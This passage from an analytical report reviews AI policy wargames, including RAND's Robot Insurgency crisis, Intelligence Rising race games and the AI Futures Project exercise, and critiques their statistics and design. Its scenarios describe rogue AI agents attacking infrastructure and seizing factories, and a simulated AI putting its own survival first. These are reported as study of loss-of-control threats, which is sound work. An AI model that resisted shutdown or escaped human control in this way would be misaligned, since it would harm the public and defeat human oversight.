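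Human players are not a perfect standard either. League and Dawson note that players' backgrounds and moods are hard to control for, and that games push people to act when real governments would often wait. A volunteer from the finance ministry who plays a union leader for a day is, like a model, relying on a theory of how union leaders behave. It is more useful to compare a model with people who hold the job being played. Payne summarises an earlier experiment that compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to adjust to differences between opponents.

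Payne concludes that simulation with AI is valuable only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. Hardly anyone has recorded how ministers, employers and unions behave when AI adoption is at 41 per cent, so there is little to calibrate against. Models can still help rehearse an exercise, because they don't need to behave like real union leaders to reveal mistakes in it. Before the officials arrive, the labour ministry's control team could have models play the exercise 50 times to find injects that contradict earlier decisions, milestones that nobody reaches and measures missing from the table of effects.

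## How notes from play become findings

When the day's play ends, the organisers of the ministry exercise have the teams' written decisions, a log of injects and rulings, and several notebooks of half-sentences. The minister will read perhaps ten pages, so somebody has to leave out most of what the players said. By the time a finding reaches the minister, four or five people may have made a choice about it.

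### One remark on its way to the minister

Suppose the vacancy figures arrive in year 2, and an official on the ministry team says, "I'd want to see that by size of employer before we blame AI." The table shows what happens to this remark in a careless but honest analysis.

| Stage | What the record says | Where judgement enters | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | "Ministry wants more data" | The note-taker drops the reason | A recording or transcript |
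| Debrief | Two more players agree that data were short | The facilitator chose to ask about data | The list of debrief questions |
| Sorting | "Missing capability: monitoring of AI use" | "Disputed cause" would have fitted as well | The categories, with the notes under each |
| Comparison | "Players in all four runs wanted better monitoring" | An analyst treats four different requests as one | A count by run, with the original wording |
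| Recommendation | "Set up an AI employment observatory" | The writer picks a remedy that no player proposed | The players' own proposals |

The official asked for one breakdown of figures that the statistics office already had, but the minister reads that officials want a new institution. Nobody made anything up, and each step would have looked reasonable to the person who took it.

RAND turns notes from its exercises into findings in a similar way. In the Robot Insurgency sessions that Predd and colleagues ran, a dedicated note-taker listened for the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the playbooks, or prepared response plans, they thought someone should write. Analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes and chose what to report.

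The note-takers recorded needs that players implied as well as those they stated. This makes sense because a committee that argues for twenty minutes about who launched an attack clearly needs a way to find out, even if nobody asks for one. But note-takers can also read their own expectations into what players imply. Two of the three categories of notes are lists of things to build or write, so a session will tend to produce such things, and the notes have no obvious place for the view that the government should do less.

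A simple check is to have two analysts sort the same notes separately. Suppose each marks 20 remarks out of 100 as requests for data, and 12 of those are the same remarks. They agree on 84 of the 100, counting the 72 that neither marked. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two people marking 20 remarks each at random would agree on about 68. Kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance, is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The analysts should probably rewrite their definition of a request for data before counting any.

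The debrief is the organisers' best chance to ask players for their reasons. Players should write down their answers before anyone speaks, since people tend to agree with the most senior person's account of what happened. Hindsight is harder to avoid. At the end of RAND's second turn, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first recommendations, but by then they know that AI agents launched the attack. Notes from the first turn are better evidence of what seemed sensible when China was still a suspect.

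Debrief questions also affect the findings. In two of the RAND sessions that included backcasting, players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed fitting shutdown switches to networked machines. Groups that didn't do backcasting had less reason to consider such switches, so their silence doesn't mean they approved of them.

### What a game can support

Notes like these can show that a decision depends on a fact the players don't have. RAND's players wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China was behind the attack, but to seek China's help if a rogue AI was, and they couldn't do both. One articulate group is enough to show this, because readers can judge the group's argument for themselves.

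A game can also expose a missing power or plan. When the same players wanted to know which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Someone can check with a few phone calls whether a more detailed list exists. If it does, the finding is instead that people who would need it don't know about it.

Claims that an option is no-regret need more care. RAND's players thought some measures were worth taking whoever had attacked, including stronger defences for critical infrastructure and the isolation of data centres that might be compromised. But isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised could be expensive, so this option is no-regret only in the sense that it doesn't depend on who attacked. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a wider search for no-regret options.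 In July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations worked backwards from two very different economic scenarios to actions worth taking that year under either. An action worth taking in both scenarios could still fail in a third.

Getting from a game to a claim about what will happen or which policy works is much harder. Girven describes RAND's aim as preparedness, not prediction. Predd and colleagues do hope to judge which policies are best once they have run a single scenario enough times. More runs would show which policies players prefer, but not which ones work, because the designers would still be writing the consequences.

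### How much is four out of four worth?

After-action reports often state that something happened in every run. Let p be the share of all possible runs in which a behaviour would appear. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it in all n of them is p^n. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5 per cent:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If p were any lower, the chance of an unbroken record would be less than one in twenty. The last column is calculated the same way for a record with one exception.

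| Number of runs | Lower bound if all show the behaviour | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 6 | 61% | 42% |
| 26 | 89% | 83% |

A behaviour seen in four out of four runs could therefore occur in slightly fewer than half of all runs. It would have to appear in 59 out of 59 to raise that lower bound to 95 per cent. The bound also depends on the exact count. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 RAND games and attributes one warning about job losses to players in "nearly every game". The bound is 83 per cent if that means 25 games and 78 per cent if it means 24.

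These figures assume that the runs are independent, use the same scenario, and draw players from one population. The 26 games cover two scenarios. If they split evenly, a behaviour that appeared in every game would have a bound of only 79 per cent for each scenario. Independence fails if players know one another or work in the same place. If the games took place at five institutions and everyone within an institution thought alike, the 26 runs would be worth about five independent ones, and the bound would fall to 55 per cent.

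The formula also applies only if the analysts named the behaviour before they read the notes. Suppose 100 themes could come up, each with an even chance of appearing in any run. About six would appear in all four runs by chance, and an analyst looking for common themes would find them.

Finally, a run may count as showing a concern when only one person raised it. If each of 12 players has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning civil rights, the subject will come up in 93 per cent of runs. In a series of four runs, there is about a 75 per cent chance that it will come up in every one. A reader who sees that result may assume there was a consensus, even though about four in five players never mentioned the subject.

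Even if every assumption held, the bound would apply only to play of this game. All four Robot Insurgency groups discussed who was responsible for the attack, which was to be expected because the designers had withheld that information. A hundred more runs with the same result would raise the bound to 97 per cent without showing how often real governments will face an attack they can't attribute.

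### Why runs are hard to compare

RAND's players stood in for the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main American departments meet. Few of the players had held jobs at that level.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
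| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 7 of the 50 participants had been principals, and in the third run nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Agreement between such different groups is weak evidence that a finding doesn't depend on seniority. But if the third and fourth runs disagreed, it would be almost impossible to tell why, because their players differ in age, experience and employer.

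Predd and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion. This is good practice for exploration, since leaving a confusing briefing unchanged wastes players' time. But if a later group decides faster, the new wording may be the reason. Organisers can keep a dated copy of every version and report which group saw each one.

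The players were not a random sample of officials either. RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom other invitees recommended. An official who thinks AGI is a fantasy is less likely to spend two hours playing, and would probably have asked different questions.

Sponsors can influence results through their choice of which games to fund, even if they have no say in the findings. The funders of the Robot Insurgency work include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, all of whom have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. But the team chose to emphasise loss of control over AI in this scenario, and a donor worried about that risk can draw attention to it by paying for more games about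 it.

Facilitators' memories are a weaker source than notes. Someone who has run 40 games over several years will remember the walkout and the nuclear strike better than the thirty games in which a committee asked for more information. If that person later writes that players "usually" escalate, nobody can check the claim, perhaps including the facilitator. A one-page form completed the same evening as each game would at least let people count how often players escalated.

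Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that designers who want players to leave more worried about nuclear escalation may build a different game from researchers who want to know what causes escalation. Adjudicators in teaching games sometimes steer play towards the intended lesson without saying so. An analyst who reads the notes years later may mistake that lesson for the players' own conclusion.

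Selective publication could further distort the published evidence. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the economic scenarios together cover 36 runs, while RAND has run hundreds. Other reports may cover some of the rest, and there are innocent reasons not to write up a trial run. A public list of every session, with its date and scenario, would let readers see how many went unreported.

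### Wargames as experiments

Social scientists' standard remedy for some of these problems is to prepare two or more versions of a game that differ in one respect, assign players to them at random, and run each version many times. Any large difference in behaviour between versions is then probably due to the change. *Next-generation wargames*, by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, notes that people already use wargames to study elections, trade and supply chains, so the approach isn't limited to war.

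*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) says an experimental wargame needs random assignment, controlled conditions and repeatability. It must also record behaviour with as little human interpretation as possible and avoid nudging players towards the hypothesis. The repeatability requirement alone rules out most seminar games, because organisers almost never reuse exactly the same scenario and starting conditions.

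SIGNAL is a game about three invented countries, Green, Purple and Orange, on a map of hexagons. Its rules settle every outcome without an umpire, and the online version logs each move and chat message. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to ask whether smaller, more precise nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only large nuclear weapons. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

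Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey with similar scenarios. Survey respondents were more likely to escalate when they had the new weapons, but this effect was smaller in the wargame. In both, people substituted low-yield weapons for larger ones. Surveys and wargames can therefore give different answers, though neither method shows which answer is closer to the truth. The wargame players included volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who competed for points.

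For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) recruited players with more relevant backgrounds, from government, the military and industry, as well as students. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state in a crisis. Some teams could hack their rival's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own, some were in both positions and some in neither. Schneider and colleagues expected that fear of being hacked might push teams to strike first, but they found no immediate incentive to do so. Teams that could hack their rival became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. The teams' response plans, the facilitators' notes and the transcripts helped to explain these results.

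These designs need a lot of players. With about 210 games in each condition, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages near 50 is roughly 10 points either way. With 29 teams in each, it is 26 points. Schneider and colleagues' design lets them reduce the margin to 18 points by comparing all the teams that could hack their rival with all those that couldn't, about 57 on each side. If the labour ministry assigned ten groups to the slow arc and ten to the fast one, its margin would be 44 points, so it could detect little besides a policy that nearly every group chose on one arc and hardly any chose on the other.

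Researchers have also applied the method to AI. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a crisis between the United States and China in which teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. An adoption game could likewise randomly vary the share of firms using AI and keep the rest of the briefing identical.

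Controlling a game has drawbacks, which *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes as a trade-off between analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. The cyber-nuclear game gives up some realism and engagement. Schneider, in *International Crisis Stability War Game*, describes it as one-sided, with two separate moves and no adjudication, so no umpire can bias the results, but no opponent responds to the players' moves either. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that strict rules need not limit creativity, and gives chess as an example. But chess players can only be inventive within the rules, while an official in a free-form policy game can come up with a kind of move that the designers didn't provide.

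Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that wargames have an advantage in ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a test resembles behaviour in real life. In Tecott's summary, games absorb players more than surveys do, can use experienced officials, let people argue with one another, and confront them with the consequences of their decisions. Tecott finds this promising but points out that a game can be more lifelike than a survey and still not lifelike enough when the real decision could kill millions. The choice about retraining places in the ministry exercise is less extreme, but players still don't risk losing an election over it.

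### Do players learn, and does policy change?

There is little published evidence on whether AI wargames change what participants believe, and even less on whether they change policy. Adler's view of AI risk changed after one game, and organisers often collect satisfaction scores, but neither measures what a group of players learned.

One of the closest measurements comes from a public event at Harvard University, not a game. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a session on existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Before the session, they put the risk at about 50 per cent on average. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17 per cent to 28 per cent afterwards. More confidence is useful only if people have also become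 better informed, and a survey of opinions about an unknown risk can't establish that.

The labour ministry could run a better test at little cost. If 60 officials apply for 30 places, the organisers can draw lots for the places and give the other 30 officials the briefing papers to read that afternoon. Both groups would answer the same questions before the exercise, straight after it and three months later. Some of the questions should have checkable answers, such as how long a retraining scheme takes to open. If the readers learn as much as the players, the ministry can skip the next game and save the money.

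Claims about policy usually rest on military history. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), by ARI, an American group that lobbies on AI policy, credits wargames with preparing the US Navy for its victory at Midway in 1942. American officers had spent years gaming carrier operations, and Admiral Nimitz later said that the games had anticipated nearly every aspect of the war with Japan. But officers who play enough games will also anticipate many things that never happen, and the Japanese commanders, who lost the battle, had gamed Midway too. ARI wants Congress to fund a national centre for crisis simulation, arguing in part that the Pentagon lacks measures of whether its wargames work and keeps an archive of half-documented exercises.

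To trace an exercise's effect on policy, the organisers need a record of what officials were planning before they played. If the labour ministry had already put a retraining scheme in its draft budget, the organisers can't credit the exercise with it. They could file the existing plans on the morning of the game, and a year later ask the people who wrote the new plans where each idea came from. They should also ask about ideas the ministry dropped, because a bad policy that the exercise stopped won't appear in the budget.

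## What exercises on AI crises and AI races have found

Most published exercises about advanced AI put their players into a crisis or a race. In a crisis exercise, officials have days to respond to something AI has done. In a race exercise, governments and companies compete for years to build the most powerful systems. Both kinds of exercise depend on an adoption path, though designers rarely describe one. For example, an attack on driverless cars can kill many people only if many of the cars are on the road.

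### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises last two hours, and players don't have to prepare. Usually, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Players represent their departments' interests but needn't imitate the real department heads. An expert briefs the group and answers questions. The players then work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options that their fictional staff have drafted, and recommend a response to the President. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players repeat these steps.

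Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain why the series concentrates on sudden crises. They think the effects of AGI are too large and too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly in advance, so policy will probably develop through incidents that demand a response. That is plausible, but starting from a crisis limits what the exercises can find. Players who join after something has gone wrong can notice missing emergency powers, but they can't try out a law that would have prevented the emergency and can only discuss one in the runs that include backcasting.

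### An attack with no known source

At the start of the Robot Insurgency scenario, someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have occurred around the world, according to a fictional intelligence assessment. The players must decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

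In the second turn, the designers reveal that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have started taking over factories but haven't communicated with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The delayed reveal let observers compare what the same people recommended before and after they knew the source. In the first turn, the players' preferences depended on whom they suspected.

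| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

A government that mobilises against China will struggle to get China's help a week later, so the players needed to know how sure they should be before mobilising. Suppose that being unprepared for a Chinese attack would do 1 unit of harm, and that losing China's help against a rogue AI would do 3. If p is the probability that China is responsible, the expected harm is p from not mobilising and 3(1 − p) from mobilising. Mobilising is better only if p is above 75 per cent. If the two harms were swapped, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

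Players wanted fast, reliable attribution. In this example, an investigation that quickly raised p from 50 to 70 per cent wouldn't change the best decision under either set of harms. Players who disagree about mobilising may agree about the evidence and disagree only about the harm, so note-takers could ask each player for a probability.

Uncertainty about further attacks made players more aggressive, and they said it would push them towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. In every run, they wanted to switch off machines that the attackers had infected or might infect next, but they doubted the government could do it. Many of the robots might be imports, so foreign companies would have to help. Some players thought the off switches had to be physical parts of the machines.

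Players also wanted plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and vehicles, whoever was responsible. They classed both this and isolating a data centre as no-regret actions, but planning comes closer to that description because a plan takes little effort to write.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so the companies and allies in everyone's plans might be unreachable. It is easy to check whether real emergency plans have this problem.

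Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Uncertainty about the attacker also had a large effect in games about more ordinary cyberattacks. In games described in a report published by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. One player described this as having to "hurry up and wait". The demand for better attribution may therefore be typical of any large cyberattack by an unknown party, with or without AI.

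### Claims that officials could not check

Players in the Two Moonshots exercise had to judge technical claims that China could reach AGI within twelve months and that an American company had already done so. Over six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' recommendations depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain and how much time they thought was left to act. Their estimates of the time left depended on what each player meant by AGI.

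Players who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

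The order of events may have strongly influenced those recommendations, since players heard about the Chinese programme first. RAND could test this by running a version with the company's request but no Chinese programme. If players still wanted to loosen energy rules, China could not be their only reason.

RAND ran ten *Viral Uplift* exercises with 119 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main issues included whether AI adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Players also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

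Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. People on both sides of the argument about AI can support this because it would also help in a natural pandemic. That makes it a good candidate for a no-regret action, but it also means the agreement is of little help in deciding how to govern AI.

RAND's series includes a further scenario called Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed among those due to have their own after-action reports.

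In 2026 RAND's European branch ran the exercise format abroad with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government has funded and promoted, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so people can download it and run it themselves. The government can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it has no similar leverage over people who have downloaded the rival model.

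The officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They couldn't test FlowGPT themselves and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. The officials wanted independent technical capacity and suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers.

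Shamir and colleagues don't list attribution among the main issues. The European scenario identified the attackers as criminals, while Robot Insurgency kept the attacker secret. This probably explains much of the difference. The players also differed in nationality and seniority, but the comparison suggests that designers can lead players to prioritize a question by leaving its answer out of the briefing.

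### What happened in 43 races

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, with almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing governments, such as China and the United States, and companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, anything from a scholarship programme to a naval blockade, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. It makes these choices without knowing what the other teams will do, and can keep some of its choices secret. Two actions are too few to deal with everything, so teams have to decide what to ignore.

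The facilitator decides what happens, using each team's budget and its scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power (the ability to attack or defend computer systems). Research eventually leads to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, which would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. Dice help determine whether a team's system is safe.

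When research was public, the companies almost always raced one another. They often put off safety research until the end and tried to get governments to share the cost. Teams spied on their rivals and publicly condemned underhand tactics that they themselves were using in secret. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed Western companies but generally didn't decide the outcome.

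No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players already knew the arguments about AI safety. If about 40 groups had the choice and were independent, the bound from the previous section would put the underlying rate of not delaying above 93 per cent.

That figure applies to people at the end of a game, though. Teams usually deployed in the last turn, when waiting meant losing the chance to win and the game would end before an accident could affect them. Facilitators could test how much this matters by announcing that play will continue for two turns after the first deployment.

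Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rules beside most of the patterns they report, which makes it easier to see where the rules may have caused a pattern.

| Pattern in the games | Rule or ruling that encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could respond | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| Global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New AI products created problems that lowered stability unless players dealt with them |
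| China nationalised its AI companies more easily than the United States did | The American team had to pass extra checks that represented Congress or the courts |
| Elections disrupted American strategy | The American team faced an election every two turns, with dice helping to decide the result |
| Cyberattacks often decided the final turn | Teams could build up cyber power in secret |

The facilitators' ruling on nationalisation was an assumption of the game, so repeating it in 43 games adds no evidence for it, though it may describe American politics well. The Chinese government and company teams, however, spent most of their turns planning jointly, even though facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to work together. This is evidence about how the players, who were mostly in Europe and the United States, imagined China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues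 found that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and doubted that confidence in a role made the portrayal accurate.

Races were also dangerous partly because each team rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. Several teams often reached transformative AI in the final turn. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one team, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. Separate rolls make sense if companies use very different methods. If they all rely on the same safety technique, their systems may succeed or fail together, and the chance of a good ending would stay close to 70 per cent however many took part.

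Treaties to slow down or share development were rare, and players often broke them. The facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. This can happen without widespread bad faith. If each of four parties independently has a 16 per cent chance of defecting, at least one defection is more likely than not, because 0.84 to the fourth power is just under one half. A treaty that could survive one defection would do much better in such a game than one that needed everybody to comply.

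Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a military attack by whichever side was losing, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now consider such guarantees, for both democratic and non-democratic governments, critical to a good outcome when a single system becomes dominant. These opinions are informed, but they are based on scenarios the facilitators helped write.

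Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people designed the games, ran them and wrote the paper, and that they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks. The three made some rulings differently, which makes the games harder to compare. They also discussed their experiences regularly, so their recollections aren't independent. Players came largely from circles interested in AI risk, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take that risk seriously. The facilitators filled in a form about what happened for only 17 of the 43 games.

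The analysis also leaves out games with a "policy tree", a feature added in 2023 to reflect newer research on governing advanced AI. This omission particularly affects Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that government players struggled to think of inventive regulation and usually reacted too late. If the policy tree gave players better ideas, the excluded games would show whether governments failed for lack of ideas or for some other reason, such as having only two actions a turn.

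### A race that starts near the finish

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The exercise lasts four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Play starts in April 2027 of the project's *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

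Most games end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Sometimes governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. Whether the AI follows human intentions varies between games and doesn't necessarily depend on what players do. In the game Adler joined, a dice roll at the start determined that the AI would put its own survival first.

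The AI Futures Project's exercise and Intelligence Rising both usually reach extremely powerful AI, but their designers chose a path that leads there quickly. The AI Futures Project starts its exercise in April 2027 because it thinks its scenario's predictions are nowhere near robust after that month and major government intervention is unlikely before it. Players on the *AI 2027* timetable therefore have about eight months before AI becomes superhuman.

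A treaty that takes two years to negotiate can't succeed on the AI Futures exercise's timetable. The longer turns of Intelligence Rising allow time for one, and its facilitators concluded that the best outcomes come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification. To test whether diplomacy can work, an organiser would have to start the AI Futures exercise earlier and so guess at more of the background.

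How roles are assigned also limits the results. In Adler's game, one person represented everyone who works on AI safety, so the field could not split over whether to cooperate with a company. Adler also had to play a superintelligence and expected a real one to have better plans, so a human victory in such a game would be weak evidence that people could outwit a real superintelligence.

### Exercises for soldiers, lawmakers and officials

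The US Army used its May 2026 exercise to look for existing AI tools that could strengthen cyberdefence and deal with weaknesses in old systems, according to ThreatCluster's *Army Hosts AI Tabletop Exercise to Enhance Cyber Defense Against AI-Driven Attacks*. Some players in each Robot Insurgency run had also asked for AI-enabled defences. The Army's first AI exercise, in September 2025, started Project ARIA, which aims to introduce AI across Army operations. That is a more concrete result than most exercises have had, though the Army might have started a similar project anyway.

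On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a CSIS game against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, describes the game's scenario, a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027 in which China tries to slow the movement of American forces. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI systems that plan deliveries. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

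In the first of three moves, the lawmakers spread their defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. It then extended its attacks to logistics software and the companies that connect shippers with ports. In the last move, it attacked the data and AI tools used to schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that an adaptive opponent exposes weak points and that the game showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing.

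The token rule made weak points almost inevitable. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the lawmakers put three on each of the ten targets. An attacker who could see or guess this could spend the six tokens needed to win each target and take five of them. If the lawmakers instead put six tokens on each of five targets, the attacker could take the five empty ones with 15 tokens and still have enough to win a defended one. A simple program with no knowledge of Chinese doctrine could plan either attack.

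CSIS would need to compare the agent's moves with those of China specialists in the same game to show that the agent behaves like Beijing. CSIS also recommends that Congress work with think tanks like CSIS to test bills against such agents, so CSIS has an interest in the method's success.

The Canadian exercise that CIGI held with the Privy Council Office was closer to scenario planning. People from government, universities and business worked in breakout groups. This format is good for collecting ideas from people who rarely meet, but it can't show how a plan would fare against an opponent.

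### Did the scenarios produce the findings?

Players in very different crises wanted to learn sooner what was happening, and they wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself. But in each case, they were asking for what the scenario had made scarce.

| Exercise | Problem in the scenario | What players asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody knows who attacked | Rapid attribution of attacks |
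| Two Moonshots | Nobody can confirm claims about AGI | Government capacity to assess AI progress |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises | Only the developer can assess its model | Independent capacity to test AI |

How often a request came up is therefore nearly worthless as evidence. All four exercises also used the same RAND format, and the note-taking categories in the American ones favoured requests for new capabilities.

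Evidence from outside the games supports some of the requests. After the Hugging Face break-in, a government with no independent way to examine OpenAI's models would have had to rely on the company's explanation, much as the European officials in the exercise relied on FlowGPT's developer. This case is better evidence of that dependence than the number of players who complained about it.

A control group would help separate the effects of AI from those of the exercise format. RAND could give some groups a two-hour crisis about an ordinary cyberattack or a natural pandemic, with the same roles and the same kind of note-taking. If those groups also asked for early warning, back channels and public messaging plans, those requests would reflect what committees want in any emergency. Requests made only in the AI version, perhaps for people who can analyse a captured model, would be better candidates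 for AI-specific spending.

Future runs of Robot Insurgency may provide a more direct test. Smith and colleagues suggest that players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or start with better-protected infrastructure. If players agree on a response soon after they learn the source, that would support investing in attribution. Better forensics won't solve their problem if they know that a rogue AI is responsible and still can't agree on whether to work with China.

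## What exercises on AI, jobs and the economy have found

A crisis exercise begins with an event that makes officials meet, but AI can spread through offices for years without such an event. For example, a few thousand firms could stop replacing clerks who leave without prompting a cabinet meeting.

If underemployment, the share of people who have less work than they want, rose steadily from 8 to 14 per cent over four years, the monthly increase would be an eighth of a percentage point. That is too little to stand out in a monthly survey, so probably none of the 48 releases would alarm officials.

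They would also disagree about the cause. According to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, US employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 layoffs in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Some employers may have used AI as an excuse to reverse overhiring after the pandemic. Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies AI's economic effects, adds in *Brief #13* that employers attributed about 40 per cent of May's layoffs to AI, although total employment grew that month.

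Shorter turns are one way to make such a slow change playable. *World 2030* runs a simulated American economy from late 2026 to late 2030 in turns of six months. Nine groups, including AI companies, large employers, workers and the Federal Reserve, all move at once. A referee then applies accounting rules, such as how long a power station takes to build. There are three runs, one without shocks and two with different shocks in 2028.

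In all three runs, employers cut junior office hiring by about 40 per cent. Rules that required a person to check AI's work didn't save these jobs, because employers sent the checking abroad. A labour ministry could look for this offshoring in real data. The 40 per cent figure is less useful, because the runs had the same starting point and set of rules.

Most designers use a simpler method, skipping to a date when the effects have built up and describing the economy with a few indicators. They often add a second scenario in which AI spreads at a different speed.

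### Growth without enough work

The Windfall Trust's "Paper Prosperity" scenario is set in 2030. By then, economic growth has nearly doubled, but underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 per cent, and graduates are among those affected. More than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy discussed the scenario in 2026 at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington.

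The two indicators are hard for a government to reconcile. Finance ministries usually treat fast growth as a sign that the labour market doesn't need help, but six percentage points of the American labour force of about 170 million is roughly ten million people.

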